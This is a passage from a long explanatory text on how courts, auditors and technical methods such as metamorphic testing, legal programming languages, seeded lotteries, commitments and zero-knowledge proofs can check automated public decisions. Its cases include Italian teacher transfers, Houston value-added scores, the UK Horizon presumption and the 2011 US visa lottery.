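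The Consiglio di Stato (2019), Italy's highest administrative court, avoided the difficulty in its April judgment by treating both phases as one procedure. Applicants had filed a single application for both, and all the contracts took legal effect on the same date. On that reading, the results appeared to conflict with the reform. The teachers' evidence therefore depended on an interpretation of the law, as do verdicts on a ten-hour driving day that runs past midnight on Sunday.

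The court had no objection to the use of software. For large procedures with objective criteria, it wrote, authorities should generally be encouraged to automate, because a program is fast and excludes careless or dishonest officials. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative act, with several consequences:

- The public must be able to learn who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it applies and which data it uses.
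- The authority must translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it.
- The rule must give a definite answer in every possible case, however unlikely, because software has no discretion of its own.
- A judge must be able to review everything, including how the authority built the system, how it entered the data, and whether the rule is reasonable.

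If a rule must give a definite answer in every case, an authority that lets a solver's internal workings break ties between equally good outcomes has arguably left part of its rule unwritten.

The teachers won, and the ministry had to pay €6,000 in costs. By then the teachers already had better posts, because in August 2017 the court had ordered the ministry to look again for suitable local vacancies.

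### Winning without a contradiction

A second case concerned the national transfer round of 2016. Teachers complained that the program had sent them to distant provinces although there were vacancies in provinces they preferred. In its December judgment, the Consiglio di Stato (2019) noted that the challengers in the April case had proved individual breaches of the law, whereas these teachers attacked the method itself for its lack of transparency. The teachers also won, because the court held that nobody being able to understand how the algorithm assigned the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure.

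The ministry had assumed that whatever the algorithm did was lawful. The court held that an authority must always prove this and explain it in technical terms. The burden of proof fell on the ministry even though the teachers had proved no individual error, whereas in New Jersey it shifted because the challengers had a better map. The court also drew three principles from European law: people have a right to know that an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic; a human must be able to check and overrule the decision; and the algorithm must not discriminate. A software supplier cannot invoke trade secrets against these duties, because a company that provides its tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

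Other Italian courts reasoned similarly. In May 2019 TAR Lazio (2019), the regional administrative court in Rome, held that a decision without reasons undermines the right to go to court, because neither the teacher nor the judge can follow how the authority reached it. Four years later, the Tribunale di Bari (2023), still dealing with the transfers, held that using an artificial intelligence system does not make a procedure lawful, and that someone has to show that the system actually applied lawful criteria.

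Even after a court rules against secrecy, someone has to examine the program to find out whether any particular teacher was assigned to the wrong post. The ministry refused access to the transfer algorithm in September 2016, and a teachers' union challenged the refusal before TAR Lazio and won. According to Molise Tabloid, computer experts from two universities in Rome found the source code confused, incomplete and redundant, and noted that it was written in two programming languages, one of them ancient. The experts were working at the union's request, and a badly written program can still assign posts correctly. Their more serious finding was that the program handled its input data incorrectly.

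### Scores that nobody could recompute

In Houston, Texas, secrecy prevented teachers from checking the scores used to rate them. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated many of its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it kept secret even from the district. Anyone with the program and the data could have repeated the calculation, because it did not involve searching for a best outcome.

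The district divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and gave the lowest rating to teachers whose result was below −2. A teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, although the difference was meaningless. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), found that the district neither checked the scores itself nor paid anyone else to. The district also conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The union's expert had failed to do so too, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district would not promptly correct a mistake it found in one score, because SAS would have to rerun the whole analysis,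 which would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed after a drug test. The laboratory had destroyed their samples, and an appeal court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to arrange their own tests of the samples. A description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. By the same reasoning, teachers facing dismissal needed a way to check their own scores, which a leaflet about the method did not provide.

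The Italian court required disclosure, but the judge in Houston let SAS keep its trade secrets. The judge wrote that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm without violating its employees' rights, the remedy is to overturn the policy. A third option, in principle, is a zero-knowledge proof, which could show that SAS had run a fixed program correctly without revealing the program.

The teachers also argued that the scores were biased, unstable and too loosely related to good teaching, but the court dismissed this claim because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Only the claim about checking the scores survived, and it never reached trial. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that in October of that year the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers based on "unverifiable"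 scores. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### How many people have to compare notes

A Houston teacher could not check a score without data about all the other teachers, but the Italian teachers only had to compare themselves with a colleague lower on the list. In *Auditability in School Choice*, Grigoryan and Möller propose a way to measure this difference. They assume that each applicant knows only their own ranking of the schools, their priority score at each school, and the place they got. A group of applicants detects a breach if the announced rule could not have given them their places, whatever everyone else's rankings and scores were. A rule's *auditability index* is the number of applicants needed to detect a breach in the worst case.

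Under a *serial dictatorship*, applicants choose in a published order, and each takes the place they like best among those left. If the rule is broken, two applicants can always show it. The first person in the order to get the wrong place should have got a school that still had room at their turn, because everyone earlier got the right place. Someone later in the order now has the place at that school, so the earlier person prefers the later person's school to their own, which the rule never allows.

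*Immediate acceptance* also has an index of two. Each school first considers the applicants who ranked it first and permanently accepts those with the highest scores. Any places left go to applicants who ranked the school second, and so on. In any breach, at least one applicant lost a place to another who ranked the school lower, or who ranked it the same but had a lower score.

Blitz Quotidiano, summarising a newspaper report, wrote that the Italian program for hiring teachers considered preferences first and scores second. If so, a teacher could properly lose a post to a lower-scoring colleague who had ranked it higher, and comparing scores alone would not be enough to show that the decision was wrong.

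Under *deferred acceptance*, a school's acceptances are provisional. A rejected applicant applies to the next school on their list and can displace someone there who has a lower score. The index for this rule equals the number of applicants, so a breach may stay hidden until all of them share their information.

Three applicants are enough to see why. Clara, David and Emma apply to three schools with one place each:

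| School | Applicant who ranks it first | Order of priority at the school |
|---|---|---|
| North | Clara | David, Emma, Clara |
| South | David | Clara, Emma, David |
| East | Emma | Emma, then the others |

Clara's second choice is South and David's is North. Since all three have different first choices, deferred acceptance gives everyone their first choice. Suppose the authority instead sends Clara to South and David to North. They compare notes and find that each would prefer the other's place. But the rule could have produced this result if Emma had applied to North first:

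1. Emma has priority over Clara at North, so North rejects Clara.
2. Clara applies to South and displaces David.
3. David applies to North and displaces Emma.
4. Emma applies to East and gets the place.

Clara and David cannot rule this out until Emma tells them she ranked East first. In a similar case with 1,000 applicants, any of the other 998 could have been in Emma's position, so all of them would have to disclose their rankings.

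Grigoryan and Möller's result concerns the worst case. In the example, the wrong assignment violates nobody's priority, since David has priority over Clara at North. If a school had turned Clara away and admitted someone with lower priority, she and that person could together have proved the breach, because deferred acceptance never does that. In either case, a supervisor with everyone's rankings and scores can check the assignment more easily, by quickly rerunning deferred acceptance.

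*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) describes work by Hakimov and Raghavan on how publishing feedback such as cutoffs (the lowest score each school admitted) can let students check their own assignments without seeing anyone else's data. But cutoffs alone would not reveal the mistake in the example. Clara would see that her score at North was below David's, and David would see that his score at South was below Clara's, so both would conclude that they had the best places open to them.

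Similar chains can hide a false application. Suppose Emma really did apply to North first, using a false address to get priority over Clara. She ends up at East, where her address made no difference. An official who checked only the claims that secured a place would find nothing wrong, although the false address kept both Clara and David out of their first choices. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) examines which priority claims an authority has to check.

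Grigoryan and Möller (2023), in *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, list Boston, New York, Denver and Chicago among the cities that use deferred acceptance, and Seattle, Minneapolis and Miami-Dade among those that use immediate acceptance. Deferred acceptance lets parents safely rank schools in their true order, which is a good reason to prefer it. Under immediate acceptance, a family that misses its first choice may find its second choice already full, so it can do better by ranking schools strategically. However, when a district switches to deferred acceptance, families find it harder to catch the district's mistakes.

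Auctions involve a similar choice. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, two bidders can expose any breach. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, an auctioneer can overstate that bid, and the winner needs all the other bidders to confirm that none of them bid that much.

The index also affects how much private information a lawsuit would expose and how well sampling works. With an index of two, a court can establish a breach from two people's files, but a supervisor who examines a random 10 per cent of the applicants has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a particular pair. For some breaches of deferred acceptance, a supervisor who examined all but one of the applicants would still have no proof.

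### Decisions that nobody challenges

The challengers in New Jersey had unusual advantages. The census figures were public, the law set a numerical goal, and rival maps already existed. Some of the challengers were members of Congress with a personal interest in the result. Few people who receive an automated decision have these advantages. Houston's teachers had the support of a union with more than 6,100 members, and their case still took about three years. The teachers from Bari lost in the lower court and waited more than three years for the final judgment.

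Challengers also need *standing*, a legal interest of their own in the outcome. Houston's school district argued that the teachers had to show an actual violation of their rights. The court disagreed, because the teachers wanted an order to stop the practice rather than compensation, and a realistic threat to their jobs was enough for that. Other errors, like the wrongly frozen prices that benefited station owners in the US spectrum auction, may have no obvious challenger.

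People who lose out may never know it. Grigoryan and Möller cite an inspection of Chicago's public schools for 2016–17, in which nearly 6,900 of more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions failed. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, but some principals had screened out applicants or favoured the children of employees, and one had improperly admitted her own four children, a niece and a nephew. A family that the school turned away would not have seen those files. In Boston, officials acknowledged in 2020 that an error had kept many students from applying to the city's most sought-after schools. A student's tutor, rather than the school system's auditors, had discovered the error.

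An authority that has never lost in court may still have made many wrong decisions. Suppose each wrong decision has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a successful challenge, independently of the others. An authority that has made 100 wrong decisions then has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never having lost a case. The actual chance of a successful challenge depends on who has the data, the money and a reason to sue, and nobody has measured it, whereas a supervisor who checks a random sample knows how likely a wrong decision is to be selected.

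## Testing and official audits of public software

A supervisor can also examine the program itself, without waiting for complaints about its decisions. Testers usually run a program on cases for which they already know the right answers. This works for a program that adds up pension contributions, but testers often don't know the right answers when a program looks for the best outcome. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*.

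### Running the program twice

*Metamorphic testing* can reveal errors in a program even when the tester does not know the right answers. The tester runs the program twice, changing the input between runs in a way that has a predictable effect on the right answer. If the two results do not match the predicted effect, at least one of them is wrong.

Suppose a court's program is supposed to divide Anna and Ben's five items, worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 thousand euros, as equally as possible. In fact it only sorts the items by value and gives each in turn to whoever has less so far, so it returns 17 against 13. A tester who has no idea that a 15–15 division exists could try three changes:

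| Change to the list | Effect on the smallest possible difference | Program's difference before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double every value | It doubles | 4, then 8 | Pass |
| Enter the items in reverse order | It stays the same | 4, then 4 | Pass |
| Combine the 8 and the 7 into one item worth 15 | It cannot fall | 4, then 0 | Fail |

Combining two items cannot make a more equal division possible, because every division of the shorter list is also a division of the original five items, with the 8 and the 7 kept together. On the shorter list, the program gives one partner the 15 and the other the 6, 5 and 4. That is also a 15–15 division of the original list, so the second run shows that the first run's division was not the most equal one possible.

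Doubling the values did not reveal the fault because the program makes the same choices when everything is worth twice as much. Doubling would reveal other faults, such as a program storing the value of the estate in euros as a signed 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. That program would handle an estate of €30,000 correctly and fail at €60,000.

A program can pass all three tests and still be useless. If it gave everything to Anna, its difference of 30 would double to 60 when every value was doubled, stay the same when the items were reordered, and not fall when two items were combined. A fourth test, adding two items of equal value, would catch this. The smallest possible difference cannot increase, because each partner can take one of the new items, but this program's difference would rise.

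The same idea works for large solvers, with some care. Suppose an electricity operator's solver finds a schedule costing €8.10 million. The tester adds a power station to the data, changes nothing else and runs the solver again. The lowest possible cost can't rise, since the new station can stay switched off. A second schedule costing €8.11 million isn't evidence of a fault, because the solver may have stopped before finding the cheapest schedule. But if the second run gives €8.12 million as a proven lower bound on the cost, the bound is false, because the first schedule still meets demand for €8.10 million.

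### Pairs of tax returns

Testers of tax software also face the oracle problem, even though calculating income tax requires no search for a best outcome. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models*, discussed below, explains that finding the correct result for even one taxpayer takes time and money, and that the people doing it make mistakes.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, therefore compared pairs of similar taxpayers. For example, US law gives blind people a larger standard deduction, so changing only the blindness answer from no to yes must never increase the tax. The researchers wrote 16 such rules for the 2020 tax year, covering disability, credits and deductions, and adapted them to 2018, 2019 and 2021 with little effort. They built a tool named TenForty, after the main US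 tax form, to test OpenTaxSolver, a popular open-source program. TenForty generates tens of thousands of random cases and looks for pairs that break a rule. It also summarises how the failing cases differ from the passing ones, which helps programmers locate the fault.

The tests revealed three kinds of failure. The program lacked some eligibility conditions, such as the rule that barred married people who filed separately from claiming the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Other rules failed when the calculated amount was very close to zero. An updated version that let users choose an option explicitly gave wrong results in unusual cases.

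These failures show that the program was wrong, but not how many people the errors affected, because the test cases were random rather than a sample of real taxpayers. The method also misses any mistake that affects both members of a pair equally. If the program charged everyone a rate one percentage point too high, blind taxpayers would still pay no more than others, and the test would pass.

The rules can go out of date. Starting with the 2021 tax year, Congress allowed some separated spouses to claim the earned income credit even if they file separately, so a test that forbids all such claims would now report faults in correct software. Updating the program is even harder. *Technical Challenges in Maintaining Tax Prep Software with Large Language Models* (2025), by the same research group, reports that the OpenTaxSolver project had failed to update its code correctly for new legislation,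 and examines whether language models could help. A tester can run the same pairs of returns through new code whether a person or a language model wrote it.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Another option is to have a second team write its own program and compare the results. Suppose each program is wrong on 1 per cent of cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only one case in 10,000, so agreement between them would be strong evidence that a result is correct.

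John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate program they had tested extensively.

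Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those made no mistakes. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

One shared mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but small angles have almost identical cosines, so two different angles can look equal after rounding. The programmers made the mistake independently, because they had all underestimated the same part of the problem.

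The experiment involved students and a single task, so public software won't necessarily have exactly ten times as many joint failures. But separate teams also share the specification and whatever it leaves unclear. The two groups that published methods for planning lorry routes in 2010 both left out the limits on night work. If an authority had used one method to check the other, the results could have agreed and still been illegal.

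For optimisation problems, at least, the supervisor can choose the best valid answer, even if most programs return another. If ten programs return the 17–13 division and one returns 15–15, the 15–15 division is right. Agreement matters more when every program reports that no better outcome exists, and it is most informative if the programs use different methods, such as Korf's search and the row of possible totals for the divorce law. Even then, agreement is weaker evidence than a proof that a verified checker has accepted.

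### Programming languages for tax and benefit law

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tries. Formal verification, used for the CakePB checker, shows that a program meets its specification on every possible input. For tax and benefit software, much of the difficulty is in the specification, because the specification is the law itself.

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for such laws. The programmer puts each piece of code directly beneath the article of law that it implements, so a lawyer can compare the two. Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, often many pages later, and Catala code can follow the same structure.

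Suppose a family benefit is €100 a month. One article of the law reduces it to €50 for families with high incomes, and another raises it to €150 for families with a disabled child. In most programming languages, the programmer would test one condition before the other, and a high-income family with a disabled child would get whichever amount came first in the code. In Catala, if the programmer has not given either exception priority, the program stops with an error when both apply, and someone has to find out how the law applies to these families.

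The researchers also proved that the core steps of Catala's compiler, which translates Catala code into a form a computer can run, preserve the code's meaning. When they translated the French rules on family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the official implementation.

The French tax directorate calculates income tax with code written in a programming language of its own, which dates from 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2021), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, worked out exactly what programs in this language mean and wrote a new compiler, which they validated on the directorate's private test cases. The directorate then began moving to the new compiler. This work gives good evidence about what the code computes, but it does not show that the code follows tax law.

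Even a phrase like "one month later" can be ambiguous. One month after 31 January could be the last day of February or the first of March, and standard software packages give different answers. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) presents a tool that finds the places in a program where the choice between such dates could change the result. The tool found several in a Catala version of the French rules on housing benefits. An official or a court still has to resolve each ambiguity.

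A lawyer and a programmer who read an article of law together can both misread it, and the compiler will then carry their mistake into the program. Tax and benefit laws also generally prescribe a calculation, whereas software for a law that requires the best outcome needs a solver as well. Even a perfect translation of such a law does not guarantee that the solver's search was complete.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

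Government auditors have mostly asked different questions. In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national auditor, drew up a framework of basic requirements for government algorithms, because the government had none. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms in current use, each at a different organisation. Some did simple jobs, such as sending traffic fines to the right address. Others helped decide who should receive housing benefit or whether an applicant was medically fit to drive.

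Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Six of the organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these, the office for identity data, could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. The system the police used to forecast where and when crime was likely had no check for bias.

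The auditors chose the nine cases partly because the risks were high, so the result does not show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient. Most of the faults they describe concern the organisation around the program. These faults matter because an intruder who can alter the data can make a correct program produce wrong decisions. But an agency that knows exactly who has access to its software could still pay the wrong benefits.

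Switching off an algorithm has risks too. The Court of Audit found that when the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

By 2024 the auditors were looking at a much larger group of 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of them, and only 5 per cent were in the official register of algorithms. Supervisors would first need a reliable register, because they cannot examine a system they don't know exists.

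No public body seems to have published an audit in 2025 or 2026 that checked whether an optimisation system had found the best outcomes. Auditors who applied the Dutch framework to a kidney exchange or an electricity auction would learn who could change the data and who was responsible for the software. To learn whether patients had missed out on transplants, they would also have to rerun some matching rounds or demand certificates for them.

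### Approving tachographs

The rules for tachographs are stricter, since manufacturers need official approval before they can sell them. Under EU Regulation 165/2014, a national authority can approve a type of tachograph only after the manufacturer has obtained three certificates. One confirms that the device passed tests of its required functions, and another confirms that it passed a security evaluation. The third, issued by a European Commission laboratory, confirms that it works with other manufacturers' equipment. Approved workshops must also inspect the tachograph in each vehicle at least every two years.

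The best-known critics are the researchers at the University of Barcelona who analysed the rules on driving times. They object that the software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect the source code even though police use the records to fine drivers. Approved tachographs also used a clock that was 27 seconds off the legally required time. The EU scheme covers the recording equipment, but many disputed verdicts come from the programs that police use to interpret the records.

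The critics also have an interest, as Jespersen and colleagues disclose that Formal Vindications, which develops legal software for road transport, funded their research. The company and its academic partners count 22 documented cases in which software errors caused damage in this field, and 31 in which people had to correct automatic decisions that had led to fines. These counts show that errors happen, but without the total number of decisions, readers cannot work out how often. The clock error is firmer evidence, because anyone can compare the clock with the regulation.

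### A presumption that the computer was right

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer that produced evidence was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how this rule arose. Under section 69 of a 1984 Act, courts could not admit a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. There also had to be no reasonable grounds to believe that improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, an official body that recommends legal reforms, advised Parliament to repeal the section. The presumption replaced it in 2000. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence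 has to prove that the software was working.

The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches in the late 1990s. Independent subpostmasters ran most branches. When Horizon showed that a branch had less cash than it should, the Post Office demanded the difference and prosecuted many subpostmasters. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, there were reportedly more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The increase was a good reason to audit the software, though it did not prove that Horizon was faulty, since a better accounting system might uncover more theft. In May 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions as a group.

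A metamorphic test could have revealed at least one of Horizon's faults. When a subpostmaster moved cash between two branches, the screen could freeze, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again. In a case that came to light in Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, a transfer of £8,000 became £32,000 in the accounts. A tester could have compared the result of pressing Enter once with that of pressing it four times, without knowing the correct balance of any branch.

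### The case for the presumption

The old section 69 had defects. In one case in the 1990s, a drink-driver won an appeal because the breathalyser's clock was wrong, although the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading. The prosecution had to go to the House of Lords, then the highest court, to restore the conviction. The Law Commission also argued that most computer errors are either obvious or come from people entering wrong data.

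Section 69 also offered less protection than it seemed to. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, and held that the witness did not need to be a computer expert. By that standard, the Post Office might have satisfied the section by calling an employee who used Horizon every day and had noticed nothing wrong.

Computer evidence has since become far more common. The Ministry of Justice points out that it appears in many prosecutions for fraud, rape and other serious sexual offences, and in large numbers of driving cases. If Parliament brought back section 69 unchanged, it could apply to every text message and email. Requiring an engineer to testify about the phone would not help a defendant who admits sending the message.

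Defenders of the presumption can also blame other failures for the Horizon convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose such material. If the Post Office had disclosed it, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

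### The case against it

That defence depends on the prosecutor knowing about the fault and revealing it. A defendant who has to raise doubts about a program usually has no access to its code, error reports or records. In a February 2026 House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases, because faults can be very hard for a lone defendant to find.

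The presumption is also a poor inference from a program's general reliability. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and money is really missing from ten of them. Horizon reports all ten shortfalls correctly, but a fault also produces false shortfalls at ten honest branches. The software is then right about 99.9 per cent of the branches, yet half of the subpostmasters with reported shortfalls are innocent. Prosecutors see only the 20 branches with reported shortfalls, which include all ten errors.

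Other countries have stricter rules for digital evidence. In the March debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the Conservative peer James Arbuthnot read out comparisons that the minister had sent. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot added that criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. The comparison is brief and does not show how thoroughly courts there examine software in practice, but it weakens the claim that any stricter rule would be unworkable.

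Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions a bug in the courts service's systems that caused evidence to be lost, be overwritten or appear missing.

### Reform in 2026

The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to limit any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude material that a device records, such as messages and photographs. It also wanted to exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result. Excluding them makes sense given the number of cases involved, but is hard to justify by the distinction between generating and recording.

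In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69, then withdrew it. Her March version addressed much of the practical objection. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages would have needed no further proof. According to the fuller record in Westminster Brief, members of several parties supported the change. One of them, Beeban Kidron, asked how a defendant could make a case against a program without proper access to the system.

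Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The judges and lawyers who write those rules met on 1 May and discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). They approved draft rules on evidence from computer systems, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had taken part in the debate. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the committee made in June and which mostly took effect on 5 October, left the part on hearsay unchanged. The withdrawal of the amendments had left the presumption in place.

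The draft rules are meant to help people comply with two existing provisions, one on business documents and one, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, on statements produced by machines. Under section 129, if a computer's output depends on information a person supplied, the prosecution must prove the information was accurate. That would help a defendant whose colleague had typed in the wrong amount. It would do much less for a subpostmaster who had entered every sale correctly, because section 129 does not cover what the program did with the information.

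## Cryptographic and hardware evidence that the declared program ran

Tests and audits examine a program, but a supervisor also needs to know that the authority used that program for the decision under review. Kroll and colleagues give an example from US elections, where many jurisdictions require certified voting software. Officials under pressure to add features or correct faults have often used newer versions that may have been better but had not been certified.

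A decision that involves chance is even harder to check. A fair lottery can produce any set of winners, so a supervisor cannot tell from the winners alone whether an official ran it once or kept rerunning it until a friend won.

### The visa lottery of 2011

The United States offers 50,000 visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants, and the law requires issuing them in a strictly random order. The D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012) describes what went wrong with the lottery for 2012, which drew almost 15 million applications. The rules told the State Department to number the applications as they arrived, have a computer put each region's applications into random order, and take 100,000 winners from the top.

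The results appeared on 1 May 2011. Applicants soon complained that almost all the winners had applied on the first two days of the thirty-day entry period, and 98 per cent of them had. A new program was supposed to shuffle the applications, but it took them in the order they were stored on the hard drives. The other 2 per cent won because the database had stored some later applications in gaps between earlier ones.

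The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) voided the results because they were not a fair, random selection. About 22,000 winners had already seen their results, and some sued. They lost because the first lottery had broken the rule requiring random order. Most of them were not selected in the second lottery.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) found that the department had successfully used a commercial statistics program for years. In November 2010 managers decided to replace it with one written by a contractor. The faulty new program passed its tests, which checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. The contractor did all the testing, without the department's independent testing team. Running the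 program twice with different random numbers would have exposed the fault, because the winners would have been the same both times.

This was a mistake rather than fraud, but Kroll and colleagues report that some applicants suspect the government of choosing winners it favours. Winners can face reprisals from people who think the visas were a reward for secretly helping US agencies. Publishing the program would not have resolved these suspicions, because it apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could have reproduced the draw. Publishing the list of applicants would have exposed people who wanted to keep their applications secret.

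### Fixing the seed

A program can calculate all its random choices from one starting number, called the *seed*. The same program with the same data and seed then always selects the same winners, so an auditor can repeat the draw.

Without a fixed seed, an official can easily cheat by secretly rerunning the lottery and publishing a run in which a friend wins. With 100,000 winners among 15 million applications, each application has on average a one in 150 chance, so 1,000 reruns would give a particular friend a 99.9 per cent chance of winning at least once. An official could cheat in the same way with a solver that chooses at random between equally good kidney exchange plans.

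A fixed seed stops this only if nothing else varies between runs. A solver that stops after ten minutes may get further on a fast computer than on a slow one, and so return a different plan with the same seed. The authority should therefore limit the solver's number of steps instead of its running time.

The authority also has to prove that it did not change the seed afterwards. It can do this with a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It adds a long random number, called the opening key, to the file that contains the seed. It then applies a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. When the authority later reveals the file and the key, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that it gives the same string. No known method can find a second file and key that also give that string, so the authority cannot swap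 the file. The string also does not reveal the file. If the authority had not added the key, a short file containing only the name Anna or Ben would be easy to guess, because anyone could hash both names and see which one matched.

But an official who already knows the applicants could try 1,000 seeds in private and commit to the one that favors a friend. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend building the seed from several sources. Suppose the authority commits to the secret number 4,821 before applications open, and a public draw produces 9,350 after they close. The sum is 14,171, and its last four digits, 4171, are the seed. The authority could not choose its number to fit the draw, and anyone who rigged the draw would not know the authority's number. The seed is random if either number is random and independent of the other. A real seed would be much longer, because a computer can try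 all 10,000 four-digit seeds in moments.

One source of random numbers is not enough. An employee of the association that ran the US lottery game Hot Lotto installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used what he learned to buy winning tickets. If the association had combined the computer's numbers with a later public draw, he could not have worked out which tickets to buy from the software alone.

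Kroll and colleagues describe another way to cheat. If the program assigns random numbers to applications in the order they are listed, an official who knows the seed can rearrange the list so that a friend gets a winning number. The authority must therefore commit to the applications and their order before the public draw.

### Proving something without revealing it

If the authority can publish the program, the data and the seed, anyone can rerun the program. A *zero-knowledge proof* is useful when some of these must stay secret, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

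One classic method works for a small version of the spectrum problem. Suppose a regulator has only three channels and a list of 100 pairs of stations that would interfere on the same channel. It wants to prove that it has a valid channel plan without revealing the plan:

1. The regulator randomly swaps the names of the three channels throughout its plan, then publishes a separate commitment to each station's channel.
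2. The supervisor picks one of the 100 pairs at random.
3. The regulator opens the commitments for those two stations, and the supervisor checks that their channels differ.
4. They repeat all this many times, with new channel names and new commitments in each round.

If no valid plan exists, at least one pair shares a channel in every round, so the supervisor has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching the regulator each time. The chance that the regulator survives 2,000 rounds is at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The supervisor learns nothing about the plan, because each round reveals only two different channel names in random order, which the supervisor could have made up.

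Theorists can translate any question in NP into a colouring problem of this kind, so this method can prove any yes-answer that has a witness. One such question is whether a secret program, run on secret data, produces a particular result. Modern methods are much more efficient, and some produce a single file that anyone can check later without asking the authority anything.

### Commit, decide, prove and verify

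Kroll and colleagues combine these tools in a redesigned visa lottery. With the precautions above, it would work as follows:

1. Commit. Well before the lottery, the State Department publishes commitments to its program and to its secret part of the seed, for example in the government's official journal, the Federal Register.
2. Decide. When applications close, the department commits to each application and to their order. A public draw supplies the rest of the seed. The department then runs the program and commits to the results.
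3. Prove. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, applied to the committed applications and the seed, produced the committed results.
4. Verify. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the source code or the applicants' names. The department can open a single application's commitment for the person who submitted it, and a court can order it to open the others.

This scheme also works for decisions that an authority makes one at a time. If every proof refers to one commitment, the authority used the same program in every case. If it published the commitment before it knew who would apply, it could not have tailored the program to a particular person.

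If the department published only commitments, it could publish a meaningless string and later refuse to open it. A court could punish the refusal and assume that the missing file would have hurt the department's case. The proof in step 3 rules out a meaningless string, because the department cannot produce the proof without a real program and real data that match the commitments.

### What the proof covers

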